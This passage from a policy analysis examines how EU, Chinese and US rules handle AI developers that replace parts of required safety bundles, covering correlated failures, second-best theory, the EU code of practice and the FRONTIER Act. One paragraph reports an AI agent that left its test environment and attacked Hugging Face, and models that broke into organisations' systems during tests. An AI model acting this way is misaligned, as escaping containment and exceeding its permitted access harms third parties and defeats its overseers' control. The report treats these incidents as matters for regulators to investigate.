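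By the same arithmetic, a variant can be safer than the required bundle, because safeguards in the bundle may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time give almost perfect protection if they fail independently, but no more protection than one if they always fail together. Suppose that A and B in the original bundle had failed together 4 percent of the time, so that the system failed 0.4 percent of the time. Replacing A with an independent safeguard that failed more often than A, 20 percent of the time, would have lowered the system's failure rate to 0.2 percent.

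Dung and Mai suspect that developers rely too heavily on methods with the same weaknesses. They compared seven ways of making AI systems safer against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that developers can cheaply add to existing training, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others, having models debate in front of a human judge and directly changing a model's internal representations, had largely different weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore think research should often favour a less reliable method over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Their comparison rests on judgement rather than experiments, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

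A replacement can also make an unrelated risk worse. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys cases of this in machine learning. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs that attackers craft to fool it, can make it easier to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A developer that adopted it as a better security measure might therefore stop meeting a privacy standard in the same bundle. Adversarial training can also increase unfairness, according to *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing such interactions.

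### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theorem of the second best. In their theory, the best possible state of an economy requires several conditions to hold at once, such as every price equalling the cost of producing one more unit. They showed that if something prevents one condition from holding, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others, even where that is still possible.

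Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, considers an economy with three equally valued goods, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. With no other distortions, taxing none of them would be best. But if there is a 10 percent tax on *Y* that nobody can remove, abolishing a tax on *Z* makes people worse off if that tax is 9.6 percent or less. People already buy too little *Y* because of the tax on it, and they buy even less when *Z* becomes cheaper. The best tax on *Z* is about 4.6 percent.

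The best tax on a good can be high, low or negative, depending on how that good interacts with others. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example from the original paper on second best, in which a country produces *X* and imports *Y* and *Z*, with a fixed import duty on *Z*. If people tend to consume *Y* together with *X*, the best duty on *Y* is higher than the duty on *Z*. If *Y* is a substitute for both other goods, the best duty on *Y* is lower than the duty on *Z* but still positive. If people tend to consume *Y* together with *Z*, the country should subsidise *Y*.

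The theorem implies that meeting nine of the ten safety standards in a bundle doesn't guarantee nine tenths of the protection, or even any improvement. This is a reason to distrust rules that let developers choose which standards to meet, but the theorem also counts against rigid all-or-nothing rules. If a developer cannot meet one standard, perhaps because its system works differently from those the drafters had in mind, the best response may be to change some of the other nine as well. Requiring those nine exactly as written could then make the system less safe.

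The theorem assumes a known goal and an economy in which everything affects everything else. Lipsey accepts that parts which don't interact can be treated separately, though he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. Safety bundles probably have more of these separable parts, such as image labels and weight security. Lipsey and Lancaster also started from conditions that together produce the best possible result. A safety bundle is usually a compromise that its drafters never showed to be the safest available, so a variant might be better than the whole bundle.

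Scholars disagree about how widely the theorem applies. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it well beyond economic policy, which gives some support for using it here. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses it as suitable for blackboard demonstrations but useless for public issues. A regulator can't use the theorem to calculate the best set of safety measures, but it is still a useful warning against assuming that partial compliance brings partial safety.

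A regulator often has to decide without knowing how the measures interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers in this position should follow the rule that would be right in an ideal economy. His argument assumes that the damage grows faster as a policy moves further from its best setting, so a step in the wrong direction loses more than a step in the right direction gains. Lipsey replied in 2012 that this reasoning favours keeping whatever policy is already in place. He then rejected the assumption, since it would mean that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. Without it, he found no general reason to prefer any policy, including the existing one.

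A developer that proposes a variant of the bundle usually has some evidence about it, and the regulator can ask for more. If the regulator knew nothing about the variant, Lipsey's reply to Ng might support keeping the existing bundle, but only on an assumption that Lipsey rejects.

### When only some firms face a safety requirement

Rules that cover only some firms can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents the best-developed model of this effect. The model treats safety as a single number, so it does not directly apply to firms that adopt only some standards.

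In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. After that, the developer brings the system to a safety level *g*, and the specialist raises it to *s* or leaves it unchanged. In the simplest version, revenue equals *s*, the developer's cost is *g*², and the specialist's cost is (*s* − *g*)². Either company can walk away, leaving both with no earnings.

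The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue evenly.

| Safety floor | Developer's level *g* | Final safety *s* | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 slightly lowers safety from the 0.5 the companies would reach without it. Once the specialist has to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. A floor just above 0.375 would have the same effect and would lower safety by about a quarter. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split, the developer takes 88 percent of the revenue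 and does half of the safety work, but the final level is still 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a weak floor on the specialist alone that lowers safety if both companies receive a share of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot have this effect. Suitable floors on both companies can raise safety and leave both companies better off. Without a rule, the companies might want to agree on the higher levels, but the specialist would save money by stopping short after the developer had done its part. A legal requirement lets the developer rely on the specialist to meet the agreed level.

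The model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and a minimum standard could not make the system less safe. The result therefore matters most for safety that buyers notice and value, and less for safety that protects other people.

### Easier enforcement

Bundles are also easier to administer. If firms may adopt or reject each of ten standards, there are 1,024 possible combinations, before counting any substitutes. With a single list, inspectors can reuse the same tests for every developer, and customers and insurers can compare developers directly. A fixed list also leaves less room to bargain over exceptions, where large companies would have an advantage because they can afford the lawyers and engineers to argue their case. Mueller and Yoo warn, however, that large companies can still influence what goes on the list.

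Uniform safeguards also carry a risk, since an attack that defeats one developer may defeat them all. Kim and colleagues found a comparable effect when they simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, against an expected 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly at many firms. Still, the simulation suggests that allowing variants would not by itself give developers different weaknesses.

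The administrative arguments justify making the bundle the default, but not banning variants. Most of them concern the cost of checking, and a regulator can charge developers for the extra work of reviewing an exception. If a developer replaces one of ten standards, the regulator has nine more pairs to check, not all 45, and developers that keep to the bundle remain easy to inspect and compare. Large companies could pay more easily, so charging applicants would preserve some of their advantage unless the regulator set lower fees for small firms.

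## What EU and Chinese AI rules do when a developer follows only part of a standard

European Union law roughly treats a full set of measures as the default but allows alternatives. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties for AI developers, who can usually meet them either in an officially recognised way or in their own way. Developers that choose their own way have more to prove, and how much more depends on the kind of AI. China has both a detailed checklist for companies that want to register a chatbot and a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content.

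### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a very large scale, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Providers must test these models, reduce the "systemic risks" they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

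These articles do not specify the methods. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that does. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

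Companies sign the code voluntarily and can choose which chapters to sign. The European Commission says that a company that opts out of a chapter can't use the code to demonstrate compliance "in that respect". The company can still use the code to demonstrate compliance in the areas covered by the chapters it signed.

When the European Commission's AI Office oversees signatories, it mainly checks whether they follow the code. The Commission says this makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. In the first year, the AI Office was also lenient with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. This ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

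Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the AI Act reserves for officially adopted European standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the text of the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the code, describes signing as creating the presumption. A company that leaves out a chapter therefore gives up easier supervision but loses no firm legal protection.

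A company that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means". It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

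The gap analysis compares a company's measures with the code even if the company rejected it. For a developer that follows nearly all of a chapter and improves on one measure, the analysis would be short. But by not signing the chapter, the developer would also expose its other measures to closer scrutiny. Bundling causes this extra scrutiny, since the developer departs from the chapter on only one measure.

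Refusing to sign the code carries no penalty in itself. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the Act sets the limit at the higher of the two. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. If not signing raised its chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €3 million, plus the extra paperwork. Nobody outside the AI Office can yet estimate that probability well. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

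### Who signed, and why some did not

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. When it announced the decision in July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta rejected the whole code that month. Its head of global affairs argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

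Neither company said that the code would stop it from using a safer measure, so their decisions are not evidence that the code blocks better safeguards. They do show that some developers will accept the disadvantages of opting out. xAI's decision also illustrates an advantage of letting companies adopt a code in parts. If companies had had to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI might have refused even the safety chapter it was willing to accept.

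### Whether a signatory can replace a single measure

A company that signs the safety chapter cannot opt out of individual measures, so it can replace one only if the chapter's wording allows this. Recital (f), in the chapter's introduction, appears to give general permission. In it, signatories recognise that a provider may be able to demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and that such innovations merit "consideration for wider adoption".

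But a recital explains the purpose of a text and doesn't release anyone from the commitments that follow. Recital (f) creates no procedure for proposing an alternative and gives nobody the job of deciding on one. Read literally, it doesn't cover a measure that is safer but more expensive, because the alternative also has to be more efficient.

The chapter's glossary is more useful to a developer with a new method. Many of the measures require something "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A better method therefore already counts as following the code under those measures, though others are stricter. The signatory has to record why it chose the method and give the AI Office its reasons on request.

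| What signatories must do | Can they do something else instead? |
|---|---|
| Adopt appropriate safety measures for the model | Yes, the listed measures are only examples |
| Adopt the listed security measures | Yes, if the alternative achieves the same objective |
| Assign responsibility for risks within the company | Yes, but only the listed structure brings a presumption that the signatory has met this measure |
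| Define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities | Only for risks outside four named groups |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Only if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, save in exceptional circumstances |

The rule on safety measures would have let OpenAI switch from refusal training to safe-completion training. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety measures, including training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A signatory can use something else if it is robust enough against attempts to get around it, and the rule doesn't set a required refusal rate.

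The chapter lists 25 security objectives and a way to achieve each. For instance, signatories should harden the interfaces that give access to the model's weights, to reduce the risk that someone steals them. One method is to limit output, which Karnofsky worried had drawn too much attention at Anthropic. Under the code, a company that found better protection against theft could use it instead.

The company would have to justify the substitution in a report on the model, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Since the company needs no advance approval, it avoids the delay that could deter it from applying to use an alternative. But it launches the model without knowing whether the AI Office will accept the alternative, and a later rejection could force an expensive change.

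Equivalence applies to each security objective separately. If a company dropped one form of protection against dishonest employees and spent the money on much stronger protection against hackers, it would not meet the objective concerning employees, even if theft became less likely overall. A substitute can also meet its own objective but weaken the system because it shares a weakness with another safeguard. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring signatories to judge whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and to test how well their safety measures withstand attack.

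The measure on responsibility for risks contains a small all-or-nothing rule. The chapter presumes that a signatory has met the measure if it adopts all four listed arrangements, as far as they suit its risks. Under these arrangements, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks. A separate executive monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the system works.

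A company with only three of the four loses the presumption, but it can still show that it has assigned responsibilities clearly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this measure. The checklist should help companies that want certainty, though officials might come to expect every company to follow it.

The chapter is least flexible about outside evaluation and reporting. A developer that believes its own tests are better than an outsider's can run both, but it usually cannot drop the outside evaluation. This restriction makes sense because the AI Office relies on evaluations and incident reports to find out whether a company's chosen safeguards work. If companies could also replace the evaluations and reports, the office would find it harder to check every other substitution.

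A signatory can therefore replace most individual safeguards, but few of the procedures for testing and reporting. The Commission's explanation of partial adoption covers only whole chapters, so it is less clear what happens if a signatory skips one of those procedures. The most natural reading is that the signatory would have to prove by other means that it meets the corresponding duty in Article 55. The AI Office might also have less trust in the rest of the signatory's compliance.

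Much depends on the AI Office's ability to judge new methods. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, a long time in AI development. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters asked for emergency updates in very rare cases and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few companies, expert staff could plausibly examine each substitution. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, which would make this much harder.

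### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions.

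One set of questions concerned the safety and security of models, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Signing the code was not among those criteria, so a non-signatory could apparently have avoided these questions by publishing the summary or joining the talks.

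Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests, so outsiders cannot compare how it treated signatories and non-signatories. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that the AI Office had contacted developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Several leading developers have signed the code, so the AI Office probably questioned at least one signatory.

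The requests also followed unusual events. In July an AI agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the code, but a regulator would want to investigate incidents like these whether or not the developer had signed. The requests are therefore weak evidence of how the Commission treats signatories in ordinary cases.

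Mätzler concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This goes further than the Act, which requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the chapters. If officials use the chapters as a checklist, a non-signatory faces much the same requirements as a signatory, with more paperwork. So far, Mätzler's conclusion is one practitioner's reading of one round of requests.

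### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers.

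The recognised way to meet the requirements is to follow a harmonised standard. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that follows all or part of such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements only to the extent that the standard covers them. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that each standard must therefore specify which requirements it covers.

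Suppose a provider follows the standard on record-keeping but designs its own form of human oversight. The authorities will presume that its record-keeping complies, and the provider must show that its oversight complies too. This is close to a pick-and-choose rule, although *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence without removing the legal duty.

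If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications". A provider may use a different technical solution but must justify that it meets the requirements to a level at least equivalent to the specification. This test is stricter than when a provider departs from a harmonised standard and only has to meet the Act itself. If the Act required an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a common specification set the error rate at 2 percent, a provider with a 3 percent error rate could not defend its system just by arguing that 3 percent was appropriate.

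Partial adoption becomes much more expensive for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider that has applied the harmonised standards may assess such a system itself. If it has applied only part of a standard, its quality management and technical documentation must be examined by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. This applies even if the provider's only departure from the standard was an improvement.

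Article 43 is narrower when the Commission itself excludes part of a standard it lists. The provider then needs a notified body only for the excluded part. Legislators could have treated a provider's own departures the same way. They may have wanted an outsider to review the whole system because one change can affect the rest, and mistakes in biometric identification can have serious consequences. But a provider that departs from a standard to make a small improvement still faces a burden out of proportion to the change.

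Most other stand-alone high-risk systems don't create this problem, because their providers do the assessment themselves whether or not they follow a standard. Some product laws, however, have an all-or-nothing rule that lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies all the relevant harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements.

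*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026) reported that the European standards bodies had missed their original 2025 target for the standards and that providers could not yet obtain the presumption of conformity. The paper describes a trial self-assessment of a system that recognises emotions from faces. Under Article 43, if no harmonised standard or common specification exists when the rules start to apply, the provider of such a system will need a notified body's assessment, however careful its own is.

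### Do voluntary standards become compulsory?

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that companies have little real choice about following harmonised standards. Proving by another method that a product meets the law takes time and money, and leaves the manufacturer at risk if an authority disagrees. They cite Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought no manufacturer would take this commercial risk. She also thought there were no realistic alternatives, since nobody has a financial incentive to write competing standards.

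*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) makes a similar argument about the Commission's original proposal. It adds that the legal requirements are often too general to apply directly, so companies use the standards to find out what they must do.

Several court cases support this view. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certificate from a private German body. The company could in theory have proved by other means that its fittings met German rules, but this was so difficult and expensive that the certificate was close to a requirement for selling in Germany. That case concerned a private national standard rather than a harmonised one. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ordered the Commission to give two non-profit organisations access to four standards that were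 previously sold, partly because people may need them to check whether a product complies.

These cases show that standards have strong legal effects, but they do not show how many manufacturers use another route or what it costs them. Medina's claim that no manufacturer would take the risk is a judgement about incentives and is not based on data. An advocate general's opinion also does not bind the Court.

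The pressure to adopt a whole AI standard will probably be strong for biometric systems, where leaving out part of the standard triggers an outside assessment. It will probably be weaker for recruitment software, whose provider assesses its own product either way and mainly has to put better evidence in its files. Among providers of general-purpose models, Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that a large company can find the alternative bearable, though a small company with few lawyers might not.

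A standard that is compulsory in practice blocks safer measures only if it is specific enough to exclude them. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Journalists found that it treated African Americans unfairly by one measure, while its maker showed that it was fair by another. Some measures of fairness cannot be satisfied together. If a standard required one of them, a developer with good reasons to prefer another might be unable to meet both.

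Gornet and Maxwell therefore want standards to define the available measures and how to calculate them, but want regulators and courts to decide which measure fits a case and what result is acceptable. Developers could follow such a standard without giving up a better approach. But following it would prove much less, so developers would gain less legal certainty.

### China's checklist for generative AI services

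In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The main benchmark is the national standard for generative AI services, which contains the refusal test described earlier. The standard is formally only recommended, so it does not by itself oblige companies to adopt it, but the authorities can use it to judge whether a service is safe enough.

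The national standard builds on a February 2024 technical document in which China's cybersecurity standards committee explained how to use such a checklist. Before applying to register, a provider had to assess its service against every item, mark each one as met, not met or not applicable, and submit the results with supporting evidence. A provider that used a different measure with the same security effect could explain this and submit proof that the measure worked.

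Under the 2024 document, a developer could therefore use an alternative to explain a missed item, but the item still counted as "not met". One unmet mandatory item reduced the overall result from full to partial compliance. The document did not state that a partial result would prevent registration, which left the decision to the authorities. They publish lists of registered services but not the assessments, so outsiders cannot tell how often they accept an alternative.

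If the authorities still follow this approach, a developer using safe-completion training could report that it had missed the 95 percent refusal rate and submit evidence that its partial answers were just as safe. This would be a considerable risk. The developer would fail the whole item on model output, and an official could reasonably decide that the security effect was not the same, because the method has weaker results on openly malicious requests. Training the model to refuse more often would be a less risky way to get the service registered, even if it made the answers to borderline questions less useful and no safer.

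China's labelling standard is stricter. It took effect in September 2025 as a mandatory national standard, and Chinese law bars companies from offering products or services that don't meet such standards. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content where the accompanying rules require one. They must also add hidden information to the file, identifying the content as AI-generated and naming the provider. The standard allows some choices, such as placing a text label at the beginning, middle or end, but it has no general exception for other methods that work equally well. Under the accompanying rules, a provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records.

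An invisible watermark, a pattern within the image or sound itself, could improve labelling because it can survive a screenshot, which removes the hidden information in the file. The Chinese rules encourage watermarks but do not accept them as a replacement for that information. Providers can use both, so this makes better labelling more expensive but does not block it. Uniform labels also help social media platforms, which have to read labels from many companies and get little use from a better watermark they cannot detect.

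The EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026 but lets companies choose how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on the subject. Under the EU's approach, a developer with a better watermark has more freedom to use it on its own, but platforms may then have to support several detection methods.

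## American AI laws that let developers write their own safety plans

American states that regulate the most capable AI models mostly let developers choose their own safety measures. Their laws require a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The plan must cover every topic the law lists, but the developer decides what to do about each one. To protect model weights, for example, one developer might limit how fast data can leave its network, while another might control staff access more strictly.

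These laws require a safety plan to cover certain topics but let the developer choose the measures. A developer that replaces a safeguard with a better one can describe it under the same topic and keep its credit for the rest of the plan. But a poor plan can also cover every topic. This leniency may also be why these laws pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law.

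### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to write a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its use of recognised standards, the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

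SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover all ten topics, but it doesn't set the thresholds, choose the safeguards, or require the framework to be good enough. A developer could replace refusal training with safe-completion training without anyone's approval by describing the new method in its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

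California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A developer that had promised a 95 percent refusal rate and switched to safe-completion training before amending the promise would be in breach, even if its model had become safer. It could avoid this by amending the promise first. It could also promise only "appropriate safeguards" from the start, so the penalty gives developers a reason to write vague plans that outsiders will struggle to check.

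SB 53 has a narrow equivalence clause. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rule satisfies the state reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. The clause doesn't cover the framework, and it accepts only federal substitutes, not ones that a developer has devised.

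New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, with a published framework at its centre. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits will make it harder for a developer to depart from its plan unnoticed, whether or not the departure is an improvement.

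### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

Federal law imposes no comparable duty, although developers have made voluntary commitments to the White House. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would still have developers write their own plans, but it would add federal minimum requirements and require outsiders to judge whether the largest developers' plans are adequate. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

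The duties in the July text grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also have a framework and a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned any revenue and so avoid the IVO requirement.

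The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations must address nine topics similar to California's, and the Under Secretary must review them every year. The bill doesn't limit how detailed the regulations may be. They could require every framework to set a threshold for biological weapons risk, which would leave developers free to choose their safeguards, or they could remove that freedom by requiring a 95 percent refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts.

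Under the July wording, a developer could also argue that the fines don't apply to a framework that covers all nine topics but misses one of the minimum requirements. The section on frameworks lists the topics without mentioning the minimum requirements, and its fines apply to violations of that section. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, so the sponsors clearly meant them to bind.

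Each year an auditor with no financial stake in the developer audits whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and describes any material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor does not assess whether the framework is any good. King compares this to a professor who checks that an essay answers the question without judging the argument.

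The developer's duty is stricter than the auditor's test, which requires only substantial compliance. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that introduced a better safeguard on 1 March but did not amend its framework until 31 March could in theory owe $30 million. The Attorney General would have little reason to seek that much if the auditor had recorded the change as an improvement, but a cautious legal department would still want to amend the framework first.

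A very large developer chooses a licensed IVO and must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It must judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both.

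The definition favours variants in one respect, because it concerns the result rather than the safety measure used. But it is a loose test. If a model's benefits were worth 100, the bundle and the variant in the earlier example (residual risks of 30 and 20) would both pass, and so would a careless variant with a risk of 90. An IVO applying the definition literally would have no grounds for preferring the safest of the three.

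If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The developer can therefore propose a different remedy and have the IVO judge it, which is the closest the bill comes to an equivalence procedure. The bill fines developers that withhold access, miss reports or mislead the government, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. The regulations may make some corrections compulsory. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model.

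To get a licence, an IVO must submit its own plan, which sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, how it will prescribe and check corrections, how it will keep its methods current, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

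The bill's clearest all-or-nothing test applies to the verifier. An applicant with excellent tests for biological and cyber risks but weak ones for loss of control would get no licence, not even for the areas it handles well. It could fill the gap by hiring a specialist subcontractor, though it would remain responsible for the result. Read literally, the test is impossible to pass, because no single element of a plan, such as a list of subcontractors, can ensure that a model is safe. The Under Secretary would presumably ask whether each element contributes enough to safety. But methods that look sound separately may miss the same failures, and only a judgement of the whole plan would catch this problem.

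The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. An IVO can defend itself on the last ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make the correction.

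This defence gives an IVO an incentive to recommend too many safeguards. An IVO that accepts an unfamiliar safeguard risks losing its licence if the safeguard fails and gains little if it works. A nervous IVO might ask the developer to keep the old measure alongside the new one, even where the two conflict.

### Where a safer measure could get stuck

A developer that wanted to use safe-completion training in place of refusal training would face these checks under the July text.

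| Check | Would the new method pass? |
|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Yes, unless the regulations prescribe refusals |
| Compliance audit | Yes, once the developer has written the method into its framework |
| IVO assessment | Yes, if the IVO accepts the evidence that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Minimum requirements for IVO assessments | Yes, unless they oblige the IVO to use a test that counts safe partial answers as failures |

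King praises the bill for keeping technical standards out of the statute, which it does, but the regulations could still impose them. An IVO can't waive a minimum requirement, and the bill creates no procedure for approving an equivalent measure. If the regulations required refusals, a developer that wanted to use an equivalent measure instead would have to wait for the Under Secretary to amend them through public notice and comment, which usually takes many months. The yearly review makes a nine-year delay, like the one for adaptive headlights, less likely. The Under Secretary could also prevent most of the problem by writing a clause into the regulations that allows equivalent measures, which the bill doesn't appear to forbid.

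### The November revision and the rival bills

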